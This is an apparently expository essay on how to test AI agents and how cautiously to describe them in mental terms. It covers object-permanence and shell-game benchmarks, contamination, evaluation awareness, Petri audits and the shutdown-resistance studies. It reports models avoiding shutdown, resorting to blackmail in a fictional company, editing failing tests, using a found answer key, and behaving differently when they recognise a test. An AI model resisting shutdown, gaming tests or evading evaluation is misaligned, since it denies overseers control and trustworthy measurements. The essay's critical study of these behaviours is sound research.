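| | Unusual states | Unusual partners | Unusual partners, with memory | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
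| Planner | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The planner earned only 8% more reward but passed almost four times as many tests with unusual states. The imitator could do well in familiar kitchens and still fail when an object was in an unexpected place.

None of the agents trained by reward scored above 65%. Starting training episodes in situations from recorded games between people raised test scores in nearly every comparison, but average reward stayed the same for agents that had trained with imitators and fell for those that had trained with planners. Average reward alone would therefore have given no reason to use the method.

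The tests do not show which agent would be better overall, because their scores don't account for how often each situation arises. If soups are almost never left on the counter, a small loss in every ordinary game could outweigh the benefit of passing that test, depending on how bad a failure would be.

Average reward has a similar weakness, because it depends on the choice of partners. Half of the 20 partners were imitators and half were planners. Agents trained with both kinds earned more reward than those trained only with imitators, but did about equally well on the tests. Knott and colleagues think the reward was higher because the training partners matched the test partners. The increase in reward also came entirely from one of the four kitchens, which has a narrow corridor that only one cook can use at a time.

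The memory tests are less convincing than the others. To check the whole set, the researchers ran the planner with its most capable settings. It passed 86% of the tests with unusual states, 95% of those with unusual partners, and 75% of the memory tests. But it kept almost no record of the past and used that record only to get itself unstuck, so a trained agent could pass most of the memory tests without remembering anything about its partner.

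A pair of matched states would test memory better. In both, the partner stands in the same place beside an empty pot. In one, it was working until a moment ago, and in the other it has been idle for the last 50 steps. The current scene is identical, so an agent that takes over only from the idle partner must be using what happened earlier.

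## Test situations for agents built on language models

To compare two kitchens that differ only in what the partner did earlier, an experimenter has to play two different histories in the game. Most of the history of an agent built on a language model is text, so the experimenter can create a different history with a few edits to a text file.

A *language model* is a neural network that continues text, and many current ones also accept images. Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding a *scaffold*, a program that sends the model its input, carries out the commands in its reply, and adds the results to the next input. A test state for such an agent has four parts.

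| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent maintains a company's calendar program |
| Conversation so far | The user's request, the agent's earlier commands and their results |
| Tools | Commands to read files, edit them and run tests |
| Files and other surroundings | The program's code, notes from colleagues |

The first three parts are in the model's input when it chooses an action, but the agent observes the files only if it opens them. An experimenter can save the whole input at one moment and submit it a thousand times, so the agent's history always matches the test situation.

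In a test with hidden objects, an experimenter could credit an agent with a search that a tool did. In Minecraft, a game of building and exploring, an agent may call a ready-made tool that looks up a block the agent could not see. *EviCraft* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, limits the model's input, requests and tools to what the agent could perceive. When one agent ran each stage of the task separately, this limit mattered only where the agent had to locate a hidden target. In two cases, removing just the line-of-sight rule closed 93% to 96% of the gap between results with and without the limit.

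### Changing one sentence

Suppose a team wants to know whether a coding agent obeys a restriction it has read in a project's files. The team builds a small calendar program in which one automated test contains a mistake, so no correct code can pass it. The user asks the agent to make every test pass. The agent has just opened the project's notes, which contain a different sentence in each of three versions. The team samples 200 continuations from each version.

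| Sentence in the notes | Edits the faulty test | Reports the mistake | Does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not change files in the tests folder | 18 (9%) | 150 | 32 |
| Do not change files in the images folder | 58 (29%) | 108 | 34 |
| The tests run every night | 62 (31%) | 104 | 34 |

A program scores the first choice by comparing the test file before and after the run, so the agent's account of its work does not affect the score.

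The rule about tests lowers the rate of edits by 22 points compared with the neutral third sentence, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 30. The rule about images is included to check whether the agent has instead learned to become more cautious after any prohibition. It lowers the rate by only 2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

All 600 continuations come from one project. Suppose the team repeats the first and third versions in four more projects and finds differences of 15, 3, 27 and 8 points. The average over the five projects is 15 points, and the interval for other projects of this kind runs from about 3 to 27. More continuations from the calendar program would hardly narrow that interval.

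*Petri* (2025) introduces a testing tool from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In one set of tests, changing a single feature revealed another policy that could explain the agents' behaviour. The researchers gave agents routine jobs in fictional organisations, such as summarising documents, and put evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. Some agents tried to disclose it. Agents sometimes did the same when the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water in the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models respond partly to the structure of the story. If the researchers had tested only harmful acts, such as dumping toxic waste, they might have concluded that the agents were responding to harm.

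### Language models in the food-finding arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, let the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro control the agent in Animal-AI. At each turn, the model received one image and replied with a short script. "Go" moved the agent a given number of units, "Turn" rotated it, and "Think" let the model write out what it saw and planned. The program ran the whole script before sending the next image. A model could send at most 30 scripts per episode.

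The researchers gave each model three attempts at each of the 40 competition tasks that the 59 children had played. They compared the results with those of the children and the ten best competition entries.

The models completed some tasks on the first two levels, which cover finding food and choosing between foods, and a few on levels 5, 6 and 8. Level 8 covers object permanence and working memory. No model beat the top competition entries on any level, and the children did better on all ten, although the models' scores fell within the children's range on four of them. The children had watched a two-minute introduction, so the researchers gave the models a worked example with images for the first three levels. It helped GPT-4o on levels 2 and 3, but Gemini did worse with it on both.

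These scores describe models from 2024, and they provide little evidence about object permanence even in those models. Each model attempted only four level 8 tasks, without matched controls. The researchers report that models often lined up almost correctly with the food and then went past it.

The scripts also cause a problem in tests with hidden objects. If food rolls behind a wall while a script is running, the model never receives an image of it. To adapt the earlier hidden-food trial, an experimenter would need to send the model images of the food falling before asking for the first script. Mecattaf and colleagues suggest controlling the agent frame by frame, or first training models on simple navigation, so that the result does not depend on how well the model steers. They also propose the object-permanence battery that Voudouris and colleagues used.

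In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli (2026) had GPT-5.1 steer a physical robot using low-resolution camera images and a fixed set of actions, and found that it kept track of objects for a short time after they left the frame. Spinelli calls the study exploratory. If the earlier images were still in the model's input, it could have looked back at them. And if an object left the frame only because the robot turned, it was still where the camera had last shown it.

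### Cups on video

Video tests avoid the steering problem because the model only has to watch and answer a question. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, began with an older test that includes videos of a ball under shuffled cups. In some videos, the cups were transparent or looked different from each other, so a single frame could give the answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 80% of the questions correctly overall, but only 36% of the 107 without such clues. On the 65 of those that also had three cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%, no better than guessing.

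Liu and Lee then generated 100 videos with three identical cups or cards and five swaps. The existing models they tested scored near chance. Most scored almost perfectly on videos with no swaps, which Liu and Lee treat as a test of object permanence alone. However, a model can also pass that test by naming where the ball was last visible.

The same policy of naming the ball's starting place could explain why accuracy collapses once the cups move. With three cups, if each pair is equally likely to swap, the ball does not move in one swap out of three. The policy would then be correct a third of the time after any number of swaps, as often as guessing. A test with two cups and five swaps can distinguish the policy from guessing, because the ball always ends on the other side and the starting place is always wrong. Liu and Lee found accuracy of about one in two with two cups, which fits guessing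 if those videos also had five swaps.

Newer models did much better later in 2026. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, tested them on Liu and Lee's videos, on sequences of still images, and on longer versions of both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in games with three cups or shells.

| | Video, 5 swaps | Video, 16 swaps | Images, 10 swaps | Images, 50 swaps |
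|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, answers at once | 30 | 32 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Sol, writes out reasoning first | 84 | 78 | 99 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writes out reasoning first | 96 | 34 | 97.6 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, answers at once | 32 | 41 | 30.8 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after training on the game | 100 | 37 | 91.6 | 38 |

GPT-6 Sol guesses the ball's position unless it can reason in writing, which lets it record the position after each swap. Any claim about what it can track must therefore say whether it could reason in writing. Claude Opus 5.5 tracks the ball through five swaps on video but does no better than chance after 16. Since it succeeds with five swaps, its failure at 16 is more likely due to a limit on how many steps it can track than to a lack of object permanence.

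### Practice on the test

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on new videos with one to eight swaps, made by the same program as the test, and on similar image games, but not on the test videos themselves. Its score on five swaps rose from chance to perfect. If the developer of a commercial model had trained it this way without announcing it, an experimenter might have mistaken the perfect score for evidence of a general ability to track objects.

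*Contamination* usually means that test items or their answers were in the training data. Liu and Lee's program can generate unlimited new videos, so a model cannot pass by memorising old ones, but the Qwen result shows that it can still benefit from practice on the same kind of video. Testing with a longer game or a different number of cups helps show how far the skill extends. A drop in performance on the longer game does not prove that a model has practised, since Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar drop and nobody has reported training it on this game.

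Language models may also have learned a classic experiment and its correct answer from papers and textbooks. *MET-Bench* (2025), which presents the shell game as text or images, reports that, as far as the benchmark's creators know, the game is not in the models' training data, though similar tasks may be. Mecattaf and colleagues prefer embodied tests partly because their scenes change as the agent acts, which leaves less to memorise. But the competition's tasks are now public, so new arenas are safer.

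An agent with web access may find the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then located the answer key and used it. Testers could not have distinguished this from successful research by the final answer alone, but they could with a record of the pages the model opened.

### Words the model did not write

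To test an agent in the middle of a long task, an experimenter can write the earlier conversation, including the agent's replies and commands. Like the scripted moves that brought a game-playing agent to a chosen state, this history may contain choices the agent would not have made, and it may be written in a style the agent would not have used.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected real coding sessions by six models and asked each model whether each session came from a test. All six judged Claude Opus 4.5's sessions to be the most like real use. Which model wrote the session accounted for 11% of the variation across all the judgements.

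The researchers then had the judging model rewrite up to nine of the last messages in each conversation. The original writer still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation, so rewriting the end of a borrowed conversation did not remove the effect.

This does not show that models recognise their own writing, because they gave almost the same average rating to sessions from their own model family as to sessions from others. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found no notable difference in how realistic the tests looked when they replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a DeepSeek model as the agent under test, but they compared only ten tests of each model.

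A safer method is to let the agent run from the start, save its input just before the choice, and change one feature of that input. Some runs will never reach the choice, so the result applies only to the kinds of run that do.

### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, as shown in its output or behaviour. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its choices in the test are a poor guide to what it will do in use. The most common measure of evaluation awareness is the share of outputs that explicitly mention a test.

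| Model | Outputs that mention a test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, before and after training against covert actions | 2.3%, then 4.5% |
| OpenAI o4-mini, before and after the same training | 0.9%, then 5.5% |
| Experimental OpenAI training run, early and late | 2.0%, then 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, over the course of training | 20%, then 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in one alignment evaluation | About 9% |

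The first three rows come from Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI. The last two give figures from Anthropic's own reports, as cited by Li and colleagues and *The Evaluation Differential*. The tests differed, so readers cannot use the table to rank the models.

Apollo Research and OpenAI compared an early and a late version of the model from the experimental run and counted the samples whose written reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated. The share rose to 20.6% in the late version. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the rise suggests that ordinary capability training can make such remarks more common. The count excludes any cases in which either version recognised a test without mentioning it.

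Apollo Research also reports that training reduced o3's rate of covert actions, such as lying or sabotaging work, from 13% to 0.4%. In counterfactual tests, reasoning about being evaluated made o3 less likely to act covertly, so part of the reduction could be a response to the tests. Only 4.5% of samples mentioned a test. If all these averages cover the same tests, written recognition of a test can explain at most 4.5 percentage points of the 12.6-point fall, though recognition that o3 did not write down could explain more.

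Asking a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test gives higher figures. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. When one transcript of each kind was picked at random, the models rated the one from a test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on how well a model would recognise tests without being asked, provided that it answers honestly.

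Models also mistake real use for a test. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as evaluations. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from real users, about 1% of the replies mentioned a test. A model's suspicion that it is being tested misleads an experimenter mainly when it is more common in the test than in real use.

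### Built situations in published evaluations

Developers now generate many of these test situations with other language models. In Petri, a researcher writes a *seed*, a short description of a scenario and what to look for. A model called the *auditor* plays the user and invents the tools and files. It can undo part of the conversation and try another approach. Another model, the *judge*, scores the transcript for behaviour such as deceiving the user.

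Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version of Petri with 181 seeds. Two auditors each run every seed on a model, and three judges score each of the 362 transcripts. Anthropic also uses such audits in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Petri*, a page of third-party notes, the audit for Claude Mythos Preview used auditors from two developers and judges from three.

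A model can recognize a test if its invented setting is unrealistic. Early auditors created tools with vague names such as "analyze_documents" and no plausible account of how they worked. Petri 2.0 adds a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and returns it for rewriting if it seems unrealistic. Anthropic also rewrote the seed instructions to include more background. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47%, compared with 22% for the new seed instructions alone and 37% for the classifier alone. Anthropic measured only awareness that the models put into words.

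As a side effect of the changes, several models acted less on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among more ordinary material, so some models missed them. An experimenter should record whether the agent opened the relevant file before counting its inaction as a choice.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code to copy. In each of their five scenarios, much as in the calendar example, the agent faced a test it could not pass honestly and was asked not to change it. They showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from a scenario and one from real use, and asked which came from the scenario. The judge chose wrongly in 4.6% of pairs with the standard auditor and 32.8% with the auditor that had real materials. If the scenarios looked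 exactly like real use, the judge would choose wrongly in 50% of pairs.

Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the more realistic tests as in the less realistic ones. Recognising a test may not affect whether the model cheats, or the tests may still not be realistic enough. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is, or is not, in a test.

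Real materials help less when the events in a test are unusual. In one scenario, the agent learned that someone would shut it down and had a chance to prevent it. Even with real materials, the judge almost never mistook this test for real use. A more detailed story raised the rate of such mistakes to 15.0%, and adding real materials to that story raised it to 19.3%. Anthropic separates avoidable clues, such as an inconsistent tool, from clues that are necessary to the question being tested. For example, an experimenter cannot test how an agent responds to a shutdown without telling it about one.

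Anthropic has since released an add-on called Dish, which can run tests with a model's real instructions and scaffold, and has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's average score still depends on how many of the seeds give it a chance to misbehave, so Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models.

An auditor that can go back and try again may also find a rare behaviour that a single attempt would miss. As with the searches for failures in games, the transcript shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

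## Describing the behaviour in human terms

Suppose an agent attempts 30 versions of the cup task and takes the correct one of the three ramps first in 21 of them. A researcher could describe this result in at least five ways, each a stronger claim than the one before.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It chose the correct ramp in 21 of 30 states | A record of its path, and a definition of "chose" fixed in advance |
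| Its choice depends on where a hidden object went | States that match in everything except where the food fell |
| It tracks hidden objects in these layouts | States in which simpler rules lead to different choices, including some where the object moves while out of sight |
| It has object permanence | Success with new kinds of hiding place, object and layout, and separate tests of memory and movement |
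| It knows the food is still there | Signs that it can use the same information for different purposes |

An agent that guessed would get 21 or more right about once in 22,000 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. But the count alone doesn't show what guided the agent. The experimenter has to move the food and see the choice change before saying that the choice depends on where the food went.

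One way to check whether the agent responds to the food is to build the 30 states as ten sets of three, with only the food's area differing within each set. A deterministic agent that ignored the food would take the same ramp all three times, so it would be right exactly once per set and score ten. To score 21, the agent must have responded to the food in at least six sets.

An agent that goes to where it last saw the food would respond the same way. "Tracks" implies that the agent's choice follows the object's current position, so the experimenter also needs to test the blackout states before using the word. Even then, the description must keep the qualifier "in these layouts" until the agent has succeeded in other layouts.

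Saying that an agent "has object permanence" makes a claim about more than the situations tested. To justify the claim, the experimenter could write down what an agent with the concept would do in situations unlike any tested so far, such as when food is carried away inside a closed box, and then test the agent in them. If the agent fails some of these tests, the experimenter can keep the claim only with evidence that the failures had another cause, such as a short memory.

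A person who knows that food is behind a wall will stop looking there after seeing someone remove it. The same person would stay away if a hazard had fallen behind the wall instead. An agent that behaved this way in both cases would have more than a habit of approaching hidden things, and it would be reasonable to say that it "knows" what is behind the wall. If "knows" also implies conscious awareness, the agent's choices cannot show whether the word applies.

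Researchers sometimes publish claims that go beyond their results. Weihs and colleagues wrote of their agent's understanding of object permanence, but its slight tendency to turn back towards a vanished object supports only the claim that its choice depends on where the object was.

### Arguments for restraint

In the 1970s, AI researchers often gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called these names "wishful mnemonics". Such a name describes what the programmer hopes the part will do, and people may then take the name as evidence that the part does it. He recommended using a meaningless label such as G0034 and then trying to convince people that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

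The same renaming exercise works on a test score. Burden and colleagues' two "fraudsters", which went where the food was last visible, scored highly on an ability called "object permanence". If the researchers had called this ability G0034, readers would have seen a number that predicted success on a set of tasks where hidden food mostly stayed where it was last visible, and would have had no reason to infer anything about how the agents treated unseen objects.

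Morgan's canon is the traditional preference for simple explanations of animal behaviour. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan stated it in 1894 in terms of higher and lower mental faculties. His dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony discover the trick by accident and improve with practice, but a visitor might have thought that Tony understood latches. Experimenters who train an agent themselves can likewise check its history, because they can record every episode.

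Morgan later added that the canon doesn't exclude a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. The canon is harder to apply to a neural network, because no accepted scale ranks what networks do from lower to higher. If an agent succeeds in tests with cups, holes, blackouts and moving boxes, a sceptic may need a separate rule to explain each success, and at some point "it keeps track of the object" becomes the simpler explanation.

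Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, ask for more care with "rich" terms such as perception, agency and theory of mind, which have long and disputed histories in the study of humans and animals. They do not object to "memory", which few people will misunderstand because it has a separate technical meaning in computing, or to "learning", which is broad enough to cover machines. Object permanence, which psychologists have disputed since Piaget, seems to belong with the rich terms.

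Describing a program's behaviour in human terms may mislead readers in three ways. Researchers in different fields may misunderstand each other if they require different evidence for the same word. Some terms have moral implications, so a reader who learns that a program has "intrinsic motivation" may infer that it has desires or even responsibilities. A familiar word may also hide what is new about a machine. Computer vision systems make different mistakes from people, for example, and a new term might describe their abilities better than "perception".

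Shevlin and Halina's main example is ToMnet, a network that learned to predict the movements of simulated agents by observing many of them. ToMnet passed a standard test of *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, to others. In this test, the observer has to predict what someone with a false belief will do. They say that psychologists would describe this as behaviour reading, since an observer can pass by following a rule, such as predicting that an agent will go to the container where the agent saw someone put the reward.

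Shevlin and Halina conclude that a system can pass such tests by reading behaviour alone. This is probably right, but ToMnet's training data doesn't prove it. A network trained only on behaviour might still learn to represent what other agents have and have not seen. Its training history makes one explanation more likely, as Tony's did, but it would take further tests to tell which is correct.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

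In 2019, Shevlin and Halina wrote that few people in AI would literally attribute beliefs or thoughts to machines. By 2025, researchers were publishing claims that language models *scheme*, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

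The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee named Nim. But when he recorded Nim's interactions with his trainers and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and repeatedly asked for an orange, with no grammatical structure. Nim may simply have learned that making more signs brought food or tickles sooner.

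Summerfield and colleagues find four faults in ape-language research that recur in work on scheming, though they say not every study has all of them.

| Fault | Example from research on AI |
|---|---|
| Reliance on anecdotes | People often repeat a story that GPT-4 hired a worker and lied to him, but leave out that a researcher had suggested the hiring service and browsed the web for the model |
| Missing hypotheses and controls | A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as cheating, so an ordinary bad move could count |
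| Weak theory | Researchers give a model one goal and hint at another, without saying which results would be scheming and which would be following instructions |
| Exaggerated interpretation | Models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and researchers concluded that they "know when they are being evaluated" |

On the last example, they point out that an image classifier can distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones without any information about whether its own computer is indoors. They also suggest a control for tests that give a model contradictory instructions, such as to finish a task and to shut down. The experimenter could give the model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much over desserts, its wavering over the shutdown is not evidence of a special concern with survival.

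A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that claims about how likely a model is to misbehave need controls, except when the aim is to find failures in a model that its developers say is safe. The exception is reasonable because a single clear failure is enough to refute the claim that a model never does something, although it doesn't establish what the failure should be called.

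The same researcher rejected the criticism of mental language. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage is little evidence of the actor's own wishes. The researcher replied that the character on stage does have beliefs and desires, and that people who use a chatbot mostly meet one character, its default assistant. An experimenter can test this version of the claim by placing the assistant in many different cover stories, including dull ones. If the assistant character has a stable aim, its choices should fit that aim across them.

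Another reply was that nobody can define strategic deception without mental terms, because a deceiver has to believe one thing and try to make someone else believe another. Summerfield and colleagues partly agree. They ask researchers who use the term to show that the system represented the truth accurately while it gave false information. An experimenter could get some of that evidence by asking the model the same question in a matched state where it gains nothing by answering falsely. If it is wrong there too, it may just be mistaken.

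Summerfield and colleagues also consider the argument that weak evidence should be enough because scheming could be so dangerous. They answer that the importance of an outcome should not change how people assess the evidence for it. Developers can still take precautions based on weak evidence, as long as they don't describe it as strong.

### Arguments for using mental terms

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended describing systems in terms of beliefs and desires in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Someone playing a chess program can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and believes what the board shows. Predicting them from its code would take far longer. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

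An experimenter can test whether describing an agent in human terms helps predict its behaviour. Suppose the experimenter uses two descriptions to predict the agent's choices in 40 new states. "It goes where it believes the food is" predicts 35 correctly, and "it goes where the food was last visible" predicts 22. The experimenter then has a good reason to talk about belief in states like these. If both descriptions predicted 35 correctly, belief would add nothing. Critics of Dennett often point out that a thermostat could be said to "believe" that a room is cold, but this predicts no more than saying that a switch closes below 18 degrees.

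The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that sceptics often compare animals with an idealised picture of human thought, and he has since made the same argument about neural networks. People also use shortcuts, make careless mistakes and misreport their reasons, so a fair comparison would hold them to the same standard.

The children whom Voudouris and colleagues tested failed many of the hidden cup tests. Nobody concluded that they lacked object permanence, and rightly, since children of that age find hidden things every day. Researchers who excuse the children's failures because of such evidence should look for similar evidence about an agent before they interpret its failures.

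Excessive caution has misled scientists before. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* recalls that earlier researchers avoided explaining animal behaviour in terms of beliefs or intentions, partly because they feared anthropomorphism. Later work found complex cognition in apes, crows, octopuses and honey bees. Controls helped make such findings credible. According to Shevlin and Halina, researchers spent forty years designing tests to rule out simpler explanations for chimpanzees' success on theory-of-mind tasks, and a consensus is beginning to emerge that chimpanzees attribute some mental states to others.

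A researcher can also define a term entirely by function. If object permanence means behaving as though unseen objects still exist, an agent can have it without experiencing anything. This definition avoids the question of consciousness, and the claim then needs the same kind of evidence as a claim about any other ability. But it works only if readers keep the definition in mind, and they may not, because people readily see minds in the behaviour of learning agents.

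### What observers infer from a learning agent

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked people to watch agents learn and explain what was happening. In the first of two studies, nine people watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. Five were students with some experience of reinforcement learning. The nine made 264 statements, of which 127 were about the agent's goals, knowledge, decisions or ways of learning. Some participants inferred that the agent wanted to cross as safely as possible, although its reward didn't include safety.

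The agent in that study looked like an elf, and the researchers had asked what was going on in its "brain", both of which could have encouraged people to describe it in human terms. For the second study, they showed 34 people a cleaning robot that had to avoid vases and a robot arm that had to push a box of medicine across a table. Each person watched three clips of each robot, from early, middle and late in its training, and answered questions about the same four themes.

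The 816 answers contained 1,105 separate statements. People described the robots as wanting to be efficient, remembering where the vases were and calculating a path. Some said that a robot had no goal or knew nothing, but these comments were rare by the last clips. Many mentioned trial and error or feedback. Only eight explicitly mentioned the mechanisms of machine learning, although everyone had read a simple introduction to reinforcement learning.

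The researchers asked people what goals they thought the robot had, so even observers who would never have mentioned goals had to consider them. The study therefore shows what kinds of mental description people give when asked, but not how often they would offer one unprompted. The researchers also didn't show clips of a robot that followed a fixed script, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the answers depended on the robot's learning.

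One observer said that a cleaning robot had learned what furniture is. The robot learned by filling in a table of values for its possible actions in each situation. If the table distinguishes situations only by the robot's square and which dirt remains, it has no entry for furniture. An experimenter could test the observer's description by moving a vase onto the robot's usual route. A robot that had learned what furniture is would avoid the vase, whereas one following this table would keep to its route.

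### A disputed case: models and shutdown

In 2025, the research group Palisade reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would shut down the machine they were running on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the group's results for 13 models. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

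Some people saw a wish to survive in results like these. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot in a related test "really doesn't want to be shut down". The article objects that, according to the transcripts, a human had told the chatbot to care.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, looked for the cause of the behaviour in Palisade's maths test. They built five versions of a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each.

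| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| The user says to allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
| The user says that allowing it has priority over everything else, and explains how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

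Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, so the 7% in the first row doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Attempts to submit answers early or save them counted as non-compliance. Sometimes the model sent no command because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown.

In its written reasoning, the model often treated the announcement as a puzzle. In 89% of the cases where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, that reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

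Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the instructions were ambiguous, since the user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. The last two rows of the table are the best evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation. One version raises the threat to the model and the other removes the conflict with its task, but the model complied in all 1,000 runs of each version. The true rate of non-compliance in each could still be up to about 0.3%.

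The clarified instructions changed both the order of priority and the explanation of how to comply, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Clear instructions may also outweigh a weak preference for staying on. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge this possibility and say their environment is too sensitive to wording to measure such a preference.

The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week replication with o4-mini, using Palisade's code. The model avoided the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs when told to allow it, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's test. It never did so in another 100 runs with instructions based on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's. That is consistent with their result, but 100 runs could easily miss a true rate of 1% or 2%.

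Neither follow-up tested Grok 4, the model that most often ignored instructions to allow the shutdown. With Palisade's clearer instructions, it still avoided the shutdown 67% of the time, and the rate fell to 2% only when it was told that the shutdown had priority over literally any other instruction. Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with this one model. This is true of the runs with an instruction to allow the shutdown, but without one, o3 and GPT-5 avoided it about as often as Grok 4. He also points out that the study covers only one task, in which continuing did no significant harm.

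In the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, a critic argued that they had explained away the wrong thing, because avoiding shutdown is dangerous even if the model doesn't value survival. Staying on is useful for almost any goal, so a model may avoid a shutdown just to finish its work. The critic added that a clear instruction may override this reasoning without removing it. A defender of the follow-up replied that a goal the user supplies is much easier to control than one the model carries from one situation to another.

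A researcher from the original project has since written that the team never claimed the models had a general survival motive, and that both groups attribute the behaviour in this test largely to a drive to complete tasks. The groups still disagree about how worrying that explanation is.

Another experiment makes it harder to dismiss self-preservation in general. Anthropic put models in a fictional company that planned to replace them. According to a passage quoted in the same comments, most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the planned replacement was their only conflict with the company. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

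Two further versions of the maths test could help separate the explanations. In one, the shutdown would stop a different program that the task depends on, but leave the model running. In the other, it would stop the model, but another model would finish the task. If the model interfered only in the first version, that would suggest it was acting to get the task completed; if it interfered only in the second, that would suggest it was acting to keep itself running. The instructions would need to be equally clear in both versions.

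### Writing up the result

A report should begin with what the agent chose, so that readers can use the result even if they reject the interpretation. It should then describe the conditions and list which rival explanations the test excluded and which it did not. The psychological term comes last, with its definition. For the 30 cup states, built as ten matched sets, the report might contain the following.

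| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Choice | The agent took the correct ramp first in 21 of 30 states (70%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 83%) |
| Conditions | One trained agent, three ramps, food out of sight for five seconds; 27 of 30 correct when the walls were transparent |
| Rivals excluded | Guessing, and a fixed preference for one ramp |
| Rivals left standing | Going to where the food was last visible |
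| Term and definition | "Sensitive to hidden food", meaning that its choice changes with where the food disappeared |

Suppose the experimenter then tests the agent with blackouts followed by two equal walls, and it chooses correctly in 17 of 20 states. An agent that guessed would do this well about once in 800 attempts, and the place where the food was last visible no longer indicates the correct wall. The experimenter can now write that the agent "tracks hidden food in these layouts", defining this as choosing according to where the food is now. One remaining alternative is that the agent goes to whichever side the food was moving towards, which the experimenter could test by having the food bounce back off a barrier during the blackout.

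The shutdown results can be described in the same order. When instructed to allow the shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply immediately in 16% of 1,000 runs. It complied every time when the user made the priority clear and explained how to comply. This is evidence against a self-preservation drive strong enough to override clear instructions in that environment, but the model may still have a weaker preference for staying on. A suitable term would be "task persistence under conflicting instructions", defined as continuing to work on a task when the user has not said whether the task or the shutdown comes first.

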